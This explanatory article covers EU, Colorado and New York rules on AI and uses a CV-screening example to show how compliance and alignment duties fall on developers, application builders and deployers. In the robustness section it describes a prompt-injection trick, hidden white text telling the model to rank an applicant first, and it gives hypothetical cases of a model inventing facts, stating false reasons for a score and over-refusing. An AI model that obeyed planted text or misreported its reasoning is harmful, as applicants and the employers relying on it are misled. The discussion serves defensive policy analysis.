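# How use-based and capability-based AI rules divide alignment work between model developers, application builders and deployers

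## What are use-based and capability-based AI rules, and what is alignment work?

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence must decide which companies a law covers and what those companies must do, and they commonly use two kinds of rules. A use-based rule applies because of the purpose or setting in which someone uses an AI system, such as hiring, lending or policing. A capability-based rule applies because of what the underlying model can do, or a proxy for it, usually the amount of computation used to train the model. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds, and American legislators have tried both.

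Under either kind of rule, someone has to do alignment work, which for these laws means the training, testing and engineering that make an AI system robust, honest and willing to refuse harmful requests. Several companies usually handle a model between its first training run and the point where it affects people's lives. Each can do some of the alignment work, and the choice of rule changes which of them has reason to pay for it.

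### The trigger and the duty-holder

A trigger is the condition that makes a law apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, describes numerical triggers as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. American banking law, for example, applies more scrutiny to banks with $250 billion or more in assets. For AI, the report lists four kinds of quantity a legislator might use: a property of the developer, such as its head count; the cost of building the model; the model's performance on tests; or the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

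Use-based triggers mostly rely on a list of purposes in the statute rather than a numerical threshold, and someone checks whether a system's purpose is on the list. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, based on its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. What a company writes in its sales material therefore helps determine whether the law applies to it.

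Whether a rule is use-based or capability-based doesn't determine whether it binds users or developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss Texas's HB 1709, a bill that state legislators considered until March 2025. The bill was use-based because it would have applied to AI decisions that materially affect someone's access to services such as banking, or to opportunities such as a job. Developers, distributors and all but the smallest business users would have had duties under it, including risk management plans and impact assessments.

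A use-based rule can apply even to a company that sells a general-purpose product. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the Act's category for sensitive uses, come close to presuming that a broadly marketed system has high-risk purposes unless its provider has clearly and consistently excluded them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that a provider who advertises a general system for recruitment may not avoid the high-risk rules by excluding that use in its terms of service.

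Conversely, the EU's duties for general-purpose models start from what the model is and can do but also address how it is used. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that offers such a model must document the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses for the firms that build on it. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess risks that stem from its use.

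Costs move between companies as well, whatever the statute's list of duty-holders. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a use-based law burdens model developers even when it leaves them alone on paper, because customers facing heavy compliance costs buy less AI. (They would rather regulate neither uses nor models but large AI companies as such.)

### Why training compute stands in for capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. As developers use more compute for training, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls predictably. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this empirical pattern as one reason compute became a reasonable proxy for capability. The paper also cites regulators' ability to count compute, detect it and trace it through a concentrated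 chip industry.

Compute is also available early. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A developer that plans 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens can work out before starting that it will need about 10^25 FLOP, which is the line above which the EU presumes a model to be among the most capable. Test results exist only after development, and *The California Report* points out the consequence: a regulator can hardly ask for careful handling of training data from a company that learns it is in scope only after release.

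Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, give another argument against testing for danger directly. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, they say, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties.

Outside verification of training compute looks possible in principle, but it is a weaker advantage than its advocates suggest. *Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists it among the metric's advantages. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that companies report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

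A larger problem is that training compute has become a less reliable proxy for capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time. This takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a model rather than train it. The much smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and mathematics while almost certainly staying under the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can sample repeatedly and reason for longer. The figures are not measurements, but it is not in dispute that more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed for a capability.

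Rules based on training compute must also define which compute counts. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, while the Biden administration's executive order on AI, since revoked, left the treatment of fine-tuning unclear. A fixed threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. Frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months. At that pace, if a threshold covers only the largest models today, the largest models in three years would exceed it by a factor of about 64.

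So the proxy misses some capable models and will include many that have become ordinary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends it only as an initial filter for choosing models to examine more closely. EU law partly takes this approach. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold.

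### The three parties, and a CV-screening tool

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job and subscribes to a CV-screening tool built by a small software firm. The firm has no model of its own. For each applicant, the tool sends the CV, the job description and written instructions over the internet to a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which a large AI company trained and runs on its own computers. The model returns a score and a short summary, and the recruiter sees a ranked list.

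The AI company is the model developer. The software firm is the application builder because it turns the model into a product for a particular purpose. The employer is the deployer because it uses that product in its own work. The applicant is a fourth party and has no contract with the software firm or the AI company.

Policy debate often divides the industry into those who build AI and those who use it. This leaves out the software firm or puts it on both sides, because it uses the model and builds the tool. The EU Act's terms do little to separate these roles, since the Act calls both the model developer and the application builder a "provider", one of a model and the other of a system, and adds "downstream provider" for a firm that integrates a model into a system. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the industry into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, and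 includes HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, among its "application deployers". Under the EU definitions, a seller of such software is a provider, and the employer who buys it is the deployer.

The middle firm matters because it knows that the input will be CVs, which the model developer doesn't, and what instructions go with them, which the employer usually doesn't. However, it cannot look inside the model or retrain it from scratch.

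A firm can fill more than one role. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which trains models and also sells applications that run on them. A deployer can also do without an application builder. A January 2024 Brookings commentary contrasted a lending model, which nobody could use to draft emails, with general-purpose models, which an employer can tell to rate or screen job applications. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a general chatbot has made a hiring tool without a hiring-software company.

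The product in the example meets both kinds of trigger. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes analysing and filtering job applications. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, adds that a tool that materially influences the decision may count as high-risk even if a human makes the final choice. If training the underlying model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the capability-based rules apply as well. One product can therefore put separate duties on the model provider and the system provider, the two kinds of provider described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

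### Robustness, honesty and refusal

Robustness means performing as intended despite unusual inputs, errors or attacks. A screening tool might accidentally garble ten years of experience by reading straight across a two-column CV. An applicant might also attack the tool by adding a line in white text on a white background that tells the model to rank them first. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which material the system reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. In the related case of jailbreaking, the user tries to persuade the model to ignore its safeguards.

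An honest model does not assert what it has reason to think is false, expresses any uncertainty it has, and does not deceive its users or overseers. Honesty differs from accuracy, so a model that misreads a smudged date has made a mistake but has not been dishonest. It is dishonest if it finds no date and presents a plausible invented one as the applicant's, or if it explains a low score by citing a reason that did not affect the score.

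Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that would cause harm. If a recruiter asks the tool to mark down any woman who seems likely to have children soon, the model should refuse. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might decline to summarise a virologist's CV because it mentions dangerous pathogens. Curl and Rozenshtein cite XSTest, a set of test prompts by Paul Röttger and colleagues, which showed models refusing clearly safe requests that only touched on sensitive subjects.

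Whether a model should refuse a request often depends on facts that aren't in the request. Suppose an employer asks a model to sort job applicants by apparent ethnicity. This is illegal discrimination if the employer acts on the result, but it is an ordinary step in auditing a hiring tool for discrimination, and the request would be worded much the same in both cases.

### Where the work gets done

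Companies can do alignment work at five points, and control passes down the supply chain from one to the next.

| Stage | What the work consists of | Who controls it in the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Choosing and filtering the text from which the model first learns | Model developer |
| Later training | Rewarding honest answers, justified refusals and resistance to planted instructions | Model developer |
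| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on examples from one field, such as CVs with expert scores | Application builder, within limits the model developer sets |
| Instructions and filters | Telling the model what to do with each CV; checking what goes in and comes out | Application builder, alongside the model developer's own filters |
| Human review | Reading, questioning and overriding the tool's output | Deployer, through screens the application builder designed |

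The first two stages shape the model's general behavior, and customers have no access to either stage. Ball and Ramakrishnan base much of their case against use-based rules on this. They argue that if training has left a model with a tendency to deceive, the people using it will have little ability to notice the problem, let alone fix it. This argument is strong for deception but much weaker for problems with two-column CVs, which the software firm can test for in an afternoon.

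Control is most mixed in fine-tuning. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the builder supplies examples and the developer decides what kinds of retraining to allow. When the developer has published the model's weights (its parameters), the builder can change the model however it likes, including in ways that damage it. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls on the surrounding platform can survive. A firm that changes another company's model in this way is called a downstream modifier. The Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is over 3 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than a small software firm could manage.

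Instructions and filters are quick and easy to change. The software firm can strip invisible text from a CV before it reaches the model, or instruct the model to quote the line that supports each claim in its summary. But instructions work only to the extent that earlier training has made the model follow them and prioritize the firm's instructions over the applicant's.

Human review is the employer's responsibility, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight of high-risk systems to competent people. In this example, a recruiter who reads the top 20 of 2,000 applications can catch a false claim that flatters a candidate in one of those summaries, but won't see the good candidate ranked 1,400th whose CV the tool garbled.

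### Who can prevent the harm, who suffers it and who pays

When deciding who should be responsible for a harm, lawyers and economists usually start with the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein apply this test to AI and find that it rarely identifies a single company. In their example, a chatbot gives false medical information to someone who relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform could have labelled the content, and the user could have checked.

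The work of preventing the white-text trick divides in a similar way. The software firm can remove hidden text for its own customers with a few lines of code. The model developer can train the model to ignore planted instructions, which costs far more but protects every product that runs on the model. The employer could read all 2,000 CVs itself, but then it would not need the tool. The software firm is probably the cheapest avoider for this fault. The answer is less clear for invented qualifications, because the firm can catch some of them but only the developer can change how often the model produces them.

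The applicant suffers most of the harm, losing a chance at a job for reasons they may never learn. The employer unknowingly loses a good hire. The software firm loses a customer only if somebody notices. The model developer loses almost nothing, because one CV is a tiny share of its traffic. Without outside rules, the companies best able to prevent the harm therefore bear little of it.

The law can change that by making one of them pay, and it matters which one. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that rules close to the point of use draw on the most knowledge of context, but can leave enforcement to companies that lack the resources or the incentive to do it well. An employer with a legal duty it can't carry out itself will ask the software firm for assurances. The software firm will then ask the model developer, which has many customers and may offer them all the same standard terms.

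## What do use-based laws require, and from whom?

The EU AI Act places most of its use-based duties on the application builder, which has to assess, document and certify the product. The deployer has to use the product properly. Under these rules, the model developer mainly has to supply information and access. Colorado's legislature adopted a different split in 2024 but abandoned it before it took effect.

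In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. It rewrote parts of Article 25, which divides responsibility between companies, and postponed the high-risk rules, so companies don't yet have to comply with any of the high-risk duties described below.

### How a system becomes high-risk

One of Article 6's two routes into the high-risk category covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that the AI must be a product covered by listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require a third party to assess the product. The 2026 amendment narrowed this route. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. White & Case's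 *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* adds that legislators took machinery out of the full regime and will set its AI requirements through machinery law.

The other route is Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The CV-screening tool falls under employment.

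A provider whose system is on the list can still argue that it poses no significant risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four possible grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgment, or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. Scoring 2,000 applicants is almost certainly profiling, so the software firm can't use the exception.

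The provider makes this judgment itself, and nobody outside the company has to check the reasoning in advance. The provider must record its reasoning before it sells the system, register the system in an EU database, and show regulators the record if they ask. A regulator that disagrees can order corrections, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and the members that supported this series of papers include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

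The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these rules by February 2026 and released a draft on 19 May. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, describe the guidelines as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, a tool can still be high-risk under the draft when a human has the final say, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for.

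### What the provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system is usually the application builder. Article 16 lists twelve obligations for providers, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The most important is to make the system meet the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending law, these requirements address bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. Addressing these problems is a good part of alignment work, and the builder is responsible for it even if it didn't train the model.

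Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must reduce those risks through design as far as technically feasible and test the system against metrics set beforehand.

Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This limit matters a great deal to a firm that rents its model. If the model sometimes invents qualifications, the software firm can make the tool quote the CV, check the quotation automatically and warn recruiters about the problem. It can also choose a different model. It can't retrain the model it rents, and Article 9 doesn't seem to require it to.

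**Data.** Article 10 requires the data used to train, validate and test a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The provider must also check the data for biases. These duties fit the software firm badly because, although it can assemble a representative set of CVs for testing, it never sees the text the model learned from. If a system involves no model training, the rules apply only to test data, but a tool that runs on another company's trained model doesn't obviously qualify for this exception.

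Checking for bias may also require data on applicants' ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data under strict conditions. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers and providers of other systems and models. A model developer can therefore run such checks when they are strictly necessary, but the amendment does not require it to.

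**Documentation.** Article 11 requires a technical file before the system goes on sale. Among other things, the file must describe any pre-trained systems or tools the provider took from other companies and how it integrated them. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system for human oversight. A person must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's score, for example, has very little basis for questioning it.

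The other technical requirements concern record-keeping, transparency and, in Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system. Before release, the provider must put the AI system through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance, attach the CE mark and register the system. If the provider later finds that the system doesn't comply, it must fix the problem.

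The provider of a hiring tool does its own conformity assessment. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an outside assessor.

Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* caps fines for breaching most of these duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A software firm with €5 million in turnover would therefore risk a fine of at most €150,000.

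### What the deployer must do

The deployer's duties, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, are lighter and mostly concern conduct. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system, follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. In the CV example, the employer has some control over the model's input because it writes the job description and probably designs the application form.

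An employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. Under a separate duty, the employer must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them, so applicants should learn that the tool is involved.

Monitoring is the nearest thing to a safety duty. If the employer has reason to think that the tool may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the regulator. It must also report any serious incident to the provider immediately. The provider could learn from these reports about failures it would never otherwise see, but only if somebody notices them.

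Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 limits this to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that bought the CV tool would have to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain would not.

None of this requires a deployer to test or improve the underlying model. But a deployer can take on all of the provider's duties, sometimes unintentionally.

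### How a firm becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three events that turn a distributor, importer, deployer or any other company into the provider of a high-risk system:

1. The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that resells the CV tool under its own brand would become the provider, though the two companies can allocate the obligations differently by contract.
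2. The company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. The company changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

A separate paragraph makes a product's manufacturer the provider of an AI safety component that goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name.

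A company can change an AI system's purpose without modifying the model. CERRE gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and connects it to a recruiting tool that filters CVs. The company writes a prompt template and doesn't modify the model, but it still becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general product a high-risk purpose.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources department later uses the tool to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. These changes probably make the retailer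 the provider.

Smaller changes are much harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for every job it advertises, retrain it each year on recent applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off using settings the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. CERRE says the classification depends a lot on how broadly the vendor wrote its original assessment. A broad assessment costs the vendor more at the start but keeps later changes within the approved range, so a customer's adjustments are less likely to count as substantial.

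Once one of the three events occurs, the original provider stops being the provider of that system, though it remains responsible for its others. This is presumably because whoever chose the risky use or made the change should answer for it. That works well when the new provider can examine the system it has taken over. A recruitment agency that has put its own logo on a system but has no engineers can't do this without help, which is why Article 25 still requires the original provider to help.

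### What the first provider and suppliers must hand over

The first provider must cooperate closely with the new one and give it the information, technical access and other assistance that it needs to comply. The Act said this from the start. The 2026 amendment spelled out what the duty includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- information about known limitations and failure modes
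- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The second item is probably the most useful to a small builder, because the first provider may have learned about a fault from thousands of other customers. But the first provider only has to share what it already knows and doesn't have to look for failures. Trade secret protection also limits what it must hand over, and the whole duty doesn't apply if the first provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one.

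Under a separate paragraph, a company that supplies a system, model, tool, service or component for use in a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with that system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply fully. The 2026 amendment added "AI model" to the list of supplied items, so this requirement clearly covers a developer that sells access to a model on its own. The handover rules might not apply to that developer, because it never supplied a "system".

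Companies that release free and open-source tools don't need these agreements, but the exemption doesn't apply to general-purpose models. A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model therefore still needs the agreements. The Act doesn't explain how the developer should reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads the weights.

The law states the agreement's aim but doesn't otherwise specify what it must contain, so a model developer may still offer only its standard terms. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can publish template contract terms, but companies don't have to use them. In June 2026 the office was still preparing guidelines on Article 25. CERRE worries instead that suppliers with no high-risk business of their own will get drawn into their customers' compliance, and it wants the office to define how far the duty extends.

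The amendment made breaches of the handover and written-agreement rules subject to the same maximum fine as other high-risk breaches. For a model developer with €20 billion in turnover, that maximum is 3%, or €600 million. The developer would be fined for failing to provide information, assist or sign a written agreement, but Article 25 does not expressly require it to retrain a model that performs badly on CVs.

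### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The European Union moved the dates because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities they needed. The rules now apply from

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, including hiring tools
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

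Article 25 is part of the postponed chapter, so its handover and written-agreement duties apply from the same dates. Until then, a builder that wants information about a model's failure modes has to negotiate for it.

A provider that has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

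A software firm that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years under the old conditions. How long this lasts in practice may depend on whether regulators treat replacing the underlying model as a significant design change, a question CERRE raised. If they do, most tools of this kind will lose their exemption quickly, because developers retire old models. Otherwise, a builder has a reason to keep its own design fixed even as the model, the tool's most important component, changes.

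### Who must do what for the CV-screening tool

Suppose instead that the software firm launches the tool in January 2028, after the rules apply.

| Company | Legal position | Main duties under the use-based rules |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplier; also first provider if it sells a general-purpose system | Sign a written agreement with the software firm; as first provider, hand over documentation, known failures and test access |
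| Software firm | Provider of the high-risk system | Manage risks, test the tool on suitable CVs, write the technical file, design for human oversight, assess conformity, register the tool and correct faults |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow instructions, assign a competent recruiter, monitor, keep logs, inform workers and applicants, suspend the tool if it looks dangerous |

The software firm has to act first. It needs the developer's information to finish its risk assessment, and it needs the finished assessment to write instructions for the employer. If the developer tells it that the model reads two-column CVs poorly, the firm can convert the layout before sending the text. If the developer doesn't know, the firm has to find out for itself. The firm has a duty to test the tool in either case.

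The employer's role can change from the one shown in the table. If it adds video analysis or uses the tool for promotions, it probably becomes the provider and needs its own conformity assessment. The software firm, as the first provider, must then help the employer. The contract between them will need to specify which settings the employer may change.

The division of duties is least clear when no software firm has built a dedicated application. CERRE considers a company that gives all its staff a general AI assistant. Its recruiters rank candidates by hand, but some ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. CERRE finds it unclear whether this changes the system's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. A strict reading would make many ordinary employers providers of high-risk AI, while a lenient one would leave this kind of screening without a high-risk provider.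 The question is harder still with an AI agent that has access to company files, because it might start comparing candidates even though no one deployed it for hiring. CERRE concludes that Article 25 is poorly suited to cases where a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour.

The model developer could also sell a hiring tool. It would then be the provider, with every duty in the software firm's row and full control over the model. The AI Office would supervise that tool, whereas national authorities would supervise the independent software firm. This is the only arrangement in which the use-based rules require the company that can retrain the model to fix a fault.

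### Colorado's different split

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the first comprehensive AI law in an American state. According to Alston & Bird, it covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as education, employment, healthcare, housing and insurance. The law defined a "developer" as anyone who built or substantially modified the system. In the CV example, that is mainly the software firm.

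Developers and deployers both had a duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers' other duties were mostly to disclose information. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2026), developers would have had to give deployers documents describing foreseeable and harmful uses, known discrimination risks and the system's limitations, along with summaries of its training data. They would also have had 90 days to report a newly discovered discrimination risk to deployers and the state's attorney general.

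Colorado's law required deployers to do much of the analysis. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes their duties to run risk management programs, carry out impact assessments and report discrimination to the attorney general. In the EU, the software firm would do most of the risk analysis for the CV tool once, for all its customers. In Colorado, each employer would have assessed its own use every year, knowing more than the software firm about its applicants but less about the software.

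Colorado's 2024 AI law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

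The replacement law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions and removes the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. Developers still have duties to provide information, though narrower ones, and must keep compliance records for three years. Deployers must tell people about the tool's role. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. EPIC objects that the legislature removed many important safety and testing requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

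The incentive to test a hiring tool now has to come mainly from liability. DLA Piper (2026) explains that Colorado's new law applies the state's existing anti-discrimination laws to automated decisions. Developers and deployers can't shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). In the EU, by contrast, Article 25 leaves much of the relationship between supplier and provider to a written agreement.

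Goodwin expects that these changes may lead companies to adopt the risk assessments that the legislature stopped requiring. That is plausible for discrimination, since a software firm that can't shift liability to employers has reason to look for bias before it sells the tool. It has much less reason to look for other faults. A tool that garbles every two-column CV harms applicants without necessarily discriminating against a protected group, and the new law gives nobody an explicit duty to test for such errors.

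New York City takes a third approach and regulates the employer alone. Its Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. A vendor can commission the audit for its customers, but the legal duty stays with the employer, which is the company least involved in developing the model.

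## What do capability-based laws require, and from whom?

Capability-based laws put nearly all their duties on the model developer, which has few under use-based rules. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce certain very large risks. California, New York and Illinois require the biggest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. These laws mostly cover disasters, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so they don't require a developer to fix a model that misreads CVs.

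The EU's model rules already apply, unlike its postponed high-risk rules.

### The EU's two tiers of model

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act regulate models, regardless of what products other companies build on them. The lower tier consists of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for this tier, but the European Commission's guidelines give an indicative one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Using the rule of thumb that training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with one billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

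A model that only transcribes speech could exceed the threshold but be too narrow to qualify, and a model below it could qualify if it is general enough. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The upper tier consists of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure.

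A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers can calculate compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends. The notification may include arguments that the model lacks the capabilities in question. If the Commission rejects them, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

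The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to a European Commission FAQ on AI agents, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can determine whether it is designated. Designation allows the Act to cover models like o1-mini, which perform well for their training compute, but the Commission has to justify each designation.

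### What every general-purpose developer must disclose

The duties in the lower tier come mainly from Article 53. They fall on the company that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based, and whether it offers the model as a download, through an online connection or inside an app. Using a model internally also counts as putting it on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that a company used only for its own research could therefore fall outside the rules.

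The developer must

- keep technical documentation on the model's design, training, testing, data, compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request
- give companies that build on the model documentation about its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

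The second item matters most to the software firm in the CV example. Since August 2025, the model developer has had to provide this documentation for new models without waiting for a request. The firm can already learn what tasks the model is intended for, what inputs it accepts and where its training data came from. However, the Commission's list of contents doesn't include test results or known faults, so the firm may learn that the model accepts PDF files but not that it reads two-column PDFs badly.

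Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two items and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and let anyone use, change and share the model for free.

Article 53 thus requires disclosure and respect for copyright. A developer could document a thoroughly unreliable model and comply.

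### What the most capable models add

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, it must protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and misuse.

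The duty to mitigate means that a developer breaks the law if it finds a serious risk and only reports it. But the Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate, a required test score or a limit on how much risk may remain. The duty also covers only systemic risks. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust, but the Act has no equivalent general requirement for models.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that Article 101, which covers fines for model developers, took effect a year later. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.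 Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

Access to the model may be the most important of these powers, because a regulator that can run its own tests doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. It still has to rely on the developer for the training compute figure.

### How the Code of Practice turns this into steps

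The Act's instruction to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" is brief for such a large task, and the details are in a voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, and developers that sign it can show compliance with the Act by following it. Other developers must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

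The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose developers, and the Safety and Security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. That chapter first has the developer write a framework, a standing policy for managing these risks. The developer then takes each model through a process that has five main steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The developer must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; humans losing control of the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for how each harm could happen.
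2. **Analyse them.** The developer tests the model, gathers outside evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It keeps monitoring after release.
3. **Decide whether they are acceptable.** The developer compares the results with criteria it has set in advance, leaving a safety margin for error. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
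4. **Mitigate.** Options include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, checking inputs and outputs, and releasing the model to a few trusted customers first. The developer must also secure the weights against theft.
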